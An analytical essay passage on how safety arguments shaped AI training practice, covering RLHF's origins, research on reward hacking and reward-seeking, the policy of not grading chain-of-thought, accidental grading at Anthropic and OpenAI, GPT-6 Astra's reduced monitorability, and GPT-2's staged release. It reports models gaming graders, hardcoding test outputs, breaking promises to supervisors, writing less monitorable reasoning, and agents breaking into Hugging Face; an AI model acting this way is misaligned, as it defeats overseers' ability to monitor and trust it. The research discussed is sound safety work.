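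*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) explained that without this penalty, a model trained to write cheerful text would drift into incoherence. The penalty also discourages a model from giving the same kind of answer every time.

### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

The idea of learning rewards from human judgments is older than the safety research that made it famous. Christiano and colleagues cite experiments from as early as 2009 in which people trained systems by giving feedback, and they say their own approach is essentially that of Riad Akrour and his co-authors in 2012 and 2014. Those earlier systems handled much simpler tasks. Modern reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it would have cost far too much.

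The 2017 team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, asked people to judge less than 1% of what their systems did. The judges compared video clips one or two seconds long and usually took three to five seconds to choose. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training with the true reward. The team also taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips, a task with no obvious way to write a reward. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time.

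Christiano and colleagues also found an early example of a system that scored well on the reward model without doing what people wanted. In some experiments, a program replaced the human judges and picked whichever clip had earned more reward in the game. When the program gave feedback only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. They concluded that people should generally keep giving feedback throughout training.

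Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. They trained it to continue passages in a requested style, and after 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarizing was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. They suspected that some of the paid judges were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and that training had therefore rewarded copying.

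The next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), describes how the team supervised its judges more closely. The judges then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The team compared its models' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. People preferred the summaries of a model trained with human feedback, which had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Some of the smaller model's advantage came from writing longer summaries.

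*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to almost anything a customer might ask. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs, mostly for prompts from OpenAI's customers. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were built from GPT-3. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach for conversation.

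### The inventors' motives

The people who developed RLHF gave safety as a reason in their papers at the time. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues wrote that systems given simple reward rules often satisfy the rule without doing what people want. They connected this to the warnings of Bostrom and Russell and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which two of them, Christiano and Dario Amodei, had helped write the year before. They argued that being able to tell systems what we really want would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

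The later papers also cite safety as a motive. Ziegler and colleagues called reward learning for language "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". Stiennon and colleagues described their methods as "motivated in part by longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". They explained that an invented fact in a summary does little damage, but that more powerful systems would make mistakes that were harder to notice and more dangerous.

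Christiano gave a fuller account in a 2023 blog post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rated highly, an idea he had written about since 2015. He expected problems with very capable systems, because people would not be able to judge the consequences of what those systems did. He wanted to work on remedies, but most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered training on human judgments too expensive to be practical. RLHF was meant to show that it was affordable, so that work on the remedies could begin.

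This case meets the timing test much better than the pneumonia study does, because the warnings were published first and the researchers cited them. The researchers also gave their reasons at the time of the work, and those reasons agree across three papers. It is harder to identify what they sacrificed. A 2017 attempt to apply the method to language looked too weak to expand, and Christiano's plans took about two and a half times as long as he expected. But OpenAI was paying the team to do research, and successful results would help their careers whatever their motive.

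There was also a practical reason to do this work. Stiennon and colleagues open their paper with the poor summaries that imitation and automatic scores produce, and they mention long-term safety only after listing their contributions. Akrour and the other earlier researchers had tried to learn from preferences before the warnings of 2014–2016. The safety argument therefore largely explains why this group worked so hard to scale up the idea when most of their colleagues thought it impractical, but not where the idea came from.

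### Why companies adopted it

A company may adopt a technique for different reasons than its inventors had. The InstructGPT paper came from OpenAI's alignment team and presents the work as research on aligning AI with human intentions, but it also makes a business case. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and the training method made answers more useful to customers than a hundredfold increase in model size did.

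Ouyang and colleagues knew that other developers might not adopt a safety technique if it lowered performance by more than a little. RLHF at first lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing some of the original training text back in, because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

The results on usefulness were also stronger than the results on harm. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but not without that request, and it was no less biased. When a user asked for toxic text, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. Ouyang and colleagues had told the contractors to put helpfulness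 first during training, and left the harder question of when to refuse for later work.

Nobody has published internal records of why most other companies took up RLHF, so timing is the main evidence. The argument had been public since 2017 and the summarization results since 2020. Yet according to *Reinforcement Learning 101*, an online introduction to the subject, RLHF became standard at the leading developers only after InstructGPT, within about a year. This timing suggests that they were responding more to a better product than to the argument.

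A company can have both commercial and safety reasons for using RLHF. A chatbot that insults customers or explains how to make a weapon is bad for business, so a company interested only in revenue would still want to control what its model writes, and would adopt RLHF as readily as one that feared disaster. How a company balances helpfulness and harmlessness when they conflict would therefore be better evidence of its motive than whether it uses RLHF.

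### The dispute over the net effect

Some people in AI safety think RLHF did more harm than good because it made AI systems profitable and sped up the race to build dangerous ones. Christiano's 2023 post is a reply to them. His case for the work has several parts:

- Researchers can't make progress on hard alignment problems until somebody has solved the easy ones. Few people would listen to a warning about how RLHF might fail if nobody had built it.
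- Building a system shows which predicted failures really happen, and Christiano thought the safety community relied too much on weak arguments about them.
- More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same technical parts.
- A safety community that avoided everything useful would have little engineering experience when it needed it.

He also denied that the harm was large. RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", he wrote, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that slowing AI down by keeping it unhelpful would lead to a sudden jump later, when people discovered what the models could do. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

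The main critic in the comments, whom Christiano calls Oliver, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. Oliver thought that RLHF was roughly the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Oliver also recalled earlier conversations in which Christiano had doubted that RLHF would have such an effect, because companies would already have been working on it if it did.

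Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, easy-to-use conversational assistant, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He estimated that human-level AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates were guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only one contribution to it.

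InstructGPT tests the claim about imitation more directly. Ouyang and colleagues compared their largest RLHF model with one of the same size that had learned only from example answers, and the contractors preferred the RLHF model about 73% of the time. This substantial difference in quality counts against the claim that imitation works nearly as well. The comparison does not show how much the difference affected sales, since customers may have cared more about price, speed or a convenient chat window.

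Participants also argued over Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for its hostile replies. Oliver took the replies as a sign of what happens to a product without RLHF, but it was an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Another participant pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggested careless training.

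### How soon others would have done it

Christiano and Oliver agreed that someone would eventually have developed RLHF, but disagreed about how long it would have taken. Christiano argued that his team was "doing it before it was a big deal commercially" and that others would have done it once it mattered. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman liked reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things, Christiano said, and would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good.

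Oliver replied that Schulman had safety motives too, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him it would speed up commercialization. Oliver also wanted to see RLHF teams at other organisations that had no connection to Christiano's circle. The only other capabilities-focused lab he knew of that had set up RLHF before ChatGPT was Anthropic, where many of the staff came from OpenAI.

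This overlooks DeepMind, which published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Sparrow is only a partial counterexample, because Geoffrey Irving, one of its authors, had led OpenAI's first work on RLHF for language models before he moved to DeepMind. In its early years, the technique seems to have spread mainly through a small group of people who already took the safety argument seriously.

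Christiano can defend himself by arguing that RLHF was coming anyway, but the more convincing that defense is, the less effect the safety argument had. Oliver can hold safety researchers responsible for an AI race only by accepting that they influenced the field's methods. Anyone who claims that the safety argument transformed machine learning without speeding it up would need to support each part of that claim separately.

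Christiano's recollection suggests that the safety argument had a fairly large influence, at least on timing. If most researchers in 2017 thought human feedback was impractical, the people who worked on it anyway probably brought its development forward by more than a few months. Without them, the field would probably still have had something similar by 2022 or soon after, given the older research on learning from preferences and the commercial value of a model that follows instructions. The safety argument probably determined who developed RLHF and when, but it spread as widely as it did because it was useful.

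### Training without human judges

Developers have since found ways to drop parts of the original method. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, summarises several methods that need no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023.

DPO follows from the penalty formula. For a fixed reward and a fixed β, the best possible trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

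r(y) = β log(π(y) / ρ(y)) + c

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In the preference formula only the difference between two rewards matters, so c cancels out. Researchers can therefore put the two models' probabilities directly into the formula and adjust the language model until it predicts people's choices, without training a reward model or running reinforcement learning. A related technique, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only a label for each answer as desirable or undesirable, so nobody has to compare pairs.

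DPO keeps the human preferences and the penalty, so it changes the engineering more than the aim. Its most obvious attraction is that it does the same job with one less network and one less stage of training, and researchers could prefer it for that reason without any safety argument.

Another change is to have a language model judge answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a list of written principles, and the developers train the reward model on its choices as well as on people's. Christiano says his team had already discussed eventually using a model's predictions of human judgments in place of newly collected ones. AI feedback costs less than paying contractors, and it might also help people supervise systems whose work they can't judge alone, so there are again both commercial and safety reasons to use it.

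The largest change has been a return to rewards that don't depend on human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a program can check whether an answer is correct or the code passes its tests. *Reinforcement Learning 101* describes R1-Zero, a research model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way, without human demonstrations, and released in January 2025. It learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering. The finished model, R1, matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

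This change can be explained without safety arguments, and in one respect it goes against them. Christiano and colleagues developed reward models because a simple rule can miss what people want, and a test for correct answers is such a rule. For example, a model can pass a programming test by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, reports experiments in four training environments with hidden loopholes, which language models often learned to exploit without being told to.

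### Models that learn to please their grader

Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Newer research studies reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and acts on that. Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that either can occur without the other. A model that decides not to fake its test results because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended. It may stop behaving well if it concludes that nobody is grading.

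Reward-seeking is hard to measure, because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader usually do the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by training copies of a model on invented documents, such as fake news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

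grader gap = share of comprehensions in copy 1 − share of comprehensions in copy 2

If copy 1 used comprehensions 80% of the time and copy 2 used them only 30% of the time (invented figures), the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. The gap was larger in the late versions than in the early ones. It stayed close to zero when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so the model had not simply become more obedient.

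In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. What the model had learned about the grader strongly affected whether the late version kept the promise, but had much less effect on the early version. Højmark and colleagues also checked their measure on gpt-oss-120b, a model with openly available weights. The gap was 33 points for the ordinary version and 86 for a version that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had deliberately trained to cheat.

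The gap has been shown to grow in only one company's model, and the result may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checked answers, and found no such effect. This was a training-course project on a different model, trained differently, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. It does give a reason not to assume that all such training makes models reward-seeking.

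Other researchers are trying to explain when it would. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average level into two parts:

change in average trait = selection + transmission

Selection is positive when outputs with the trait tend to earn more reward than outputs without it. Transmission refers to changes in the trait itself as the model changes. In short training runs on school mathematics problems, features inside the model tended to rise or fall depending on whether they occurred with correct answers at the start of training. A trait can therefore spread because it accompanies success, even if nobody meant to reward it.

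In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, in which Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a related framework. It lets researchers measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so they can test explanations that people had mostly just argued about.

*Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one.

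### Have the warnings changed training?

In their July 2026 study, Højmark and colleagues recommend that developers check for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. They announce no change to how OpenAI trains its models, though OpenAI is continuing to work with Apollo on reward-seeking. They expect reward-seeking to increase as every leading company does more reinforcement learning.

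The December framework is too recent to have influenced any model already in use. It is presented as a step towards "principled interventions", which other people would still have to design and adopt. Redwood Research has proposed one such intervention in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. Flawed training may produce some bad motive anyway, so developers would try to make that motive a harmless kind of reward-seeking. Redwood offers this tentatively, as advice to developers rather than a description of what they already do.

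Companies may have made unpublished changes. OpenAI employees helped produce both pieces of research, and an Anthropic employee co-wrote the December one, so at least some people at companies that train these models know about the warnings. But a change would be hard to attribute to safety, because any company would want to fix a programming assistant that fakes its test results to make the product better, just as any company wanted a chatbot that followed instructions.

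A company's response to the hypothesis about varied training would be more informative. Developers train on many kinds of task because they sell models for many kinds of work, so ordinary product development would not explain a developer accepting a narrower, less useful model to avoid reward-seeking. Until that happens, the clearest sign of restraint in this kind of training is some developers' earlier decision not to reward models for what they write in their reasoning.

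## The decision not to train on a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem, before they give an answer. A developer who trains such a model by reinforcement learning can base the reward on the answer alone or on the reasoning as well:

reward = score of answer + λ × score of reasoning

The number λ sets how much the reasoning counts. A developer might set λ above zero to shorten the reasoning, which saves money on every query, or to keep offensive text out of it.

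The safety argument is for setting λ to zero. People and automated monitors read the reasoning for signs that a model is about to do something harmful, which only works if the text reflects how the model reaches its decisions. Scoring the text rewards the model for writing reasoning that looks good, which may make the text a less truthful record. For example, if a developer penalizes reasoning that admits a fault, the model may admit fewer faults but still have just as many.

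When λ is zero, the reward does not penalise anything in the model's reasoning, and training favours whatever reasoning leads to good answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* gives both as reasons to expect unscored reasoning to be more useful for monitoring than a model's ordinary output.

Even when training doesn't score a model's written reasoning, the text is an incomplete record of how the model reasons. Anthropic wrote in an April 2026 risk report that it had "little confidence" in any leading model to describe its reasoning fully. It claimed only that a model probably can't do long, many-step work on a subject without some of it appearing in the text. In one test, Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it was apparently relying on the ordinary meaning of the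 words.

### The July 2025 position paper

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the argument. Of its 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Others came from Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and safety groups such as Redwood Research. Its four endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever.

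Reasoning is monitorable to the extent that someone who reads it can detect misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues asked the leading developers to do three things:

1. Develop tests of monitorability.
2. Publish the results in system cards, the documents that companies release about a new model's abilities and risks.
3. Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

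They warned that scoring the reasoning could make it less faithful, but they did not ask for a ban. They also thought scoring might teach models to reason more safely, and wrote that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in a model's behaviour.

They also listed pressures that remain when λ is zero. For example, the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people can change the reasoning too.

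### Which companies adopted the policy

OpenAI's policy is older than the position paper. In March 2025 the company published *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, which recommended against training a model's reasoning to look acceptable. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that OpenAI had worked to preserve monitoring of its models' reasoning "since our very first reasoning models", which date from 2024 (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Pachocki was answering critics in September 2026, so the March 2025 recommendation is better evidence of when the policy began.

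The position paper fails the timing test, so it cannot have caused OpenAI's policy. Pachocki co-wrote it, and he and his colleagues seem to have been urging other companies to do what OpenAI already did.

Anthropic adopted the policy later. It acknowledged in an April 2026 report that some of its older models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, which is the danger described in the safety argument. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to the systems that scored it. This apparently happened because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid doing so, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

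By April 2026, Anthropic said it did not train against chain-of-thought monitoring, with two exceptions. It reasoned that a form of oversight becomes less useful as a test once a developer has trained the model on it. The position paper may have had some influence, since five Anthropic employees had signed it and the change came around the same time or later.

Google DeepMind supplied more signatories than any other organisation. They signed as individuals, however, which doesn't establish how Google trains its models.

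OpenAI's reporting also matched much of the paper's advice. The company added monitorability results to the system cards of several earlier models, going back to o3, and released data and code so that other developers could run many of the same tests. European rules may explain some of this reporting. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI did, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's evaluations. The article mentions no duty to share the tests with other developers, so OpenAI probably released them for some other reason.

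### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies broke their own policy by mistake. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected training on office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

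A separate error had already affected Opus 4.6, exposing less than 0.01% of its samples near the end of training. Redwood Research argued that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after finding that error. Redwood guessed that one person could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have produced a fairly reliable way to prevent it.

The arithmetic supports Redwood on the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Inspecting a sample that size would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood also pointed out that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe, and that Anthropic probably took more care over the methods it did rely on.

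In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when graders could read a model's reasoning. It ran the system on past training and found that some graders had been able to read the reasoning of several released models. These graders had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings before publishing them, and Redwood responded with *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

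OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. Access to the reasoning did not affect the graders' scores in any easily measured way, and the models' monitorability stayed about the same over the affected part of training. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and found that its monitorability was the same.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said this evidence had removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubt was about scale. Suppose that training involved ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and that seeing the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the affected cases, an effect too small for OpenAI's checks to rule out. The mistake would then have influenced

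10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens

which is more than most experiments on the subject have used. OpenAI had run experiments of its own, nearly all with more affected samples than any of its released models, and found no substantial change in the properties it measured. Redwood replied that rarer properties, such as an occasional mention of a harmful goal, might respond differently. It put the chance that training had suppressed such mentions at about 3%.

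Both companies called these episodes mistakes and published them despite some harm to their reputations, which suggests that they take the policy seriously. But Anthropic's larger error went unnoticed for a long time, and OpenAI found its own only when it scanned past training, so for a while their training did not fully match the policy they intended to follow.

### What developers give up

The policy has been fairly easy to follow. When a task has a checkable answer, a program can score the answer, but scoring the reasoning would require another grader. A developer who never thought about safety might therefore also choose not to train on the reasoning.

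Unscored reasoning is also useful to the people who build the model. *CoT Monitoring* describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o to read a more advanced model's reasoning during training. GPT-4o was very effective at catching reward hacking in programming tasks, and did much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. OpenAI says the policy is for safety, but it might have adopted the same policy just for convenience and easier debugging.

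Developers who don't train on a model's written reasoning most clearly give up the money that shorter reasoning would save. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to write less, and had another language model rate its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. They then trained the model again to make its reasoning more informative.

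| Test questions | Rating before shortening | After shortening | Loss recovered by second training | Saving in length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

The average losses from shortening the reasoning were small, between 2% and 8%. A developer who refuses to shorten it at all gives up a real saving to avoid these losses, although an average can obscure the few cases that matter most for monitoring.

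The second round of training is also an objection to a strict version of the policy, because it scores the reasoning in order to make it more monitorable. For each problem, the program compares how probable the model's answer is after its own reasoning with how probable it is, on average, after all the reasoning sampled for that problem:

reward = (1 / answer length) × log(P(answer, given its own reasoning) / average P(answer))

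If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4 on average (invented figures), the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69. Reasoning that would fit any answer equally well gets no reward. The calculation doesn't use any monitor's verdict, so the model isn't rewarded for satisfying a particular monitor. Anwar and colleagues offer the technique as an addition to current practice, and it is the kind of exception that Korbak and colleagues wanted to allow.

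Monitoring its models' reasoning does add 20% to OpenAI's computing, according to TNW. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had an obvious reason to prevent another such incident, whether or not it accepted the older argument.

### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Leaving the reasoning unscored has not been enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, mostly because Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning. Astra also had much more control over its reasoning. Testers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases where the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with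 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

OpenAI was "fairly confident" that significant direct grading of the reasoning was not to blame. In its review of the earlier mistake, Redwood had already warned against focusing too much on this one cause. Companies also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on unwanted behavior, and training on answers can affect the reasoning indirectly.

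In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI later reached a similar conclusion. They found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can each increase a model's control over its reasoning, and they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to weigh such monitorability results against other evidence before releasing a model. OpenAI considered the results and still released Astra, arguing that it was better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's decision is consistent with the request, but it did not involve giving up a release.

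OpenAI promised not to accept further losses beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are well behaved. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* noted that the company had not explained how it would define this limit. If OpenAI delayed a profitable model because of the limit, that would be much stronger evidence that the argument matters than a policy that requires it to give up little.

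### Reasoning without text

Korbak and colleagues made a harder request about new architectures, the basic designs of neural networks. They asked developers to consider whether to go ahead with a design that lacks monitorable reasoning, and to explain their decision in the system card if they release the model. An ordinary transformer passes information once through a fixed stack of layers before it produces the next token. This limits how much it can compute in one pass, so it has to work through long calculations in written text, which it reads back in. Other designs let a network do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.

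One such technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, sends information through some of the layers several times before each token. A hypothetical network that runs 40 layers once and another 20 three times has an effective depth of 40 + 3 × 20 = 100, but stores only 60 layers. The company can get the performance of a larger model from a smaller, cheaper one, so refusing the technique would be a commercial sacrifice.

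In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Both Greenblatt and Pachocki had signed the 2025 paper.

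Pachocki did not deny using the technique. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), he said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. A model with so little depth would still have to write down much of its reasoning. OpenAI researchers also told critics that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. Dong Jing, summarizing the report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, adds that OpenAI did this by reducing the number of loops.

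If that account is right, OpenAI gave up some performance for the sake of monitoring, which is the best evidence in this case that the safety argument changed a technical choice. OpenAI still used the technique, but the argument would have led it to use fewer loops. How much performance it gave up is unclear, because only OpenAI knows how many loops it would otherwise have chosen. Each extra loop also takes computing time, so OpenAI might have stopped at a modest number anyway.

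Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thought The Information's journalist might have meant another technique or misunderstood this one. He argued that looping adds computation before each token, but so do the extra layers of any larger model, and neither suppresses written reasoning by itself. This is a fair objection to treating looping as uniquely dangerous. It also means that a developer who wanted to preserve readable reasoning above all else would have to limit ordinary growth in model size.

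OpenAI's own findings suggest that architecture is partly responsible for making models harder to monitor. OpenAI said in Astra's system card that architectural changes did not explain the model's greater control over its reasoning. But in November Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes, as well as better training on text in general, help models solve problems without writing anything, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

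Research on such designs does not seem to have slowed. Korbak and colleagues cited examples from 2024 and early 2025, and in September 2026 Raschka was reviewing other recent papers on looped transformers. The language model Nanbeige 4.2 also reuses its layers. Nobody has published a count comparing the work before and after the warning, so the warning may still have discouraged some projects. But according to Dong, the technique had become a popular topic inside the major AI companies. Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra than about other developers copying the technique and taking it further.

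## Holding back models, findings and training runs

A developer who thinks a technique is dangerous can keep it from other people or decide not to develop it. News reports often describe both as a company holding back its AI. Safety arguments have led to withholding far more often, and withholding requires a company to give up much less. The company can still study a finished model, use it and release it later, whereas it loses those options if it never trains the model, and a competitor may train it anyway. Conferences that reject harmful papers and creators who withdraw data sets also act after researchers have done the work, while decisions to stop doing the research, like Redmon's, are much rarer.

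### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI said it withheld them because people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk.

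OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. In May it adopted staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for harm in between. It also gave selected outside researchers early access to the larger versions.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
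| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Others could soon build the full model themselves. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had done so and would publish the result. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he argued that GPT-2 mattered less than the precedent, because researchers would need habits of caution by the time somebody built something truly dangerous.

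Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, went ahead and released a model of the same size on 22 August. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

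When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done so. Its partners had found some grounds for concern. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on without other evidence.

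The lack of visible misuse suggests that the danger in 2019 was small, especially since anyone could download the Brown model for the last ten weeks of that period. It is weaker evidence about skilled propagandists, who would have tried to avoid notice.

### Was GPT-2 a publicity stunt?

Many researchers criticised the decision. Some thought OpenAI wanted attention, since it had briefed journalists in advance and *The Guardian* reported that the program might be "too dangerous to release". Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its results harder to reproduce. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, mocked the coverage in a blog post titled *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*.

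Critics also made the practical objection that withholding the model did little to stop a government that wanted to spread propaganda, because the paper described the method well enough for a rich organisation to copy it. University researchers with small budgets, including those who wanted to study the risks, were hindered more. And OpenAI had listed possible misuses without measuring how likely any of them was.

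Defenders replied that a company can release a model later but can't take it back, so waiting is reasonable while the danger is uncertain. The delay also led to the studies at Cornell and Middlebury, which supplied some of the evidence critics had said was missing. This is a good argument for a short delay but a much weaker one for continued secrecy once the evidence is in.

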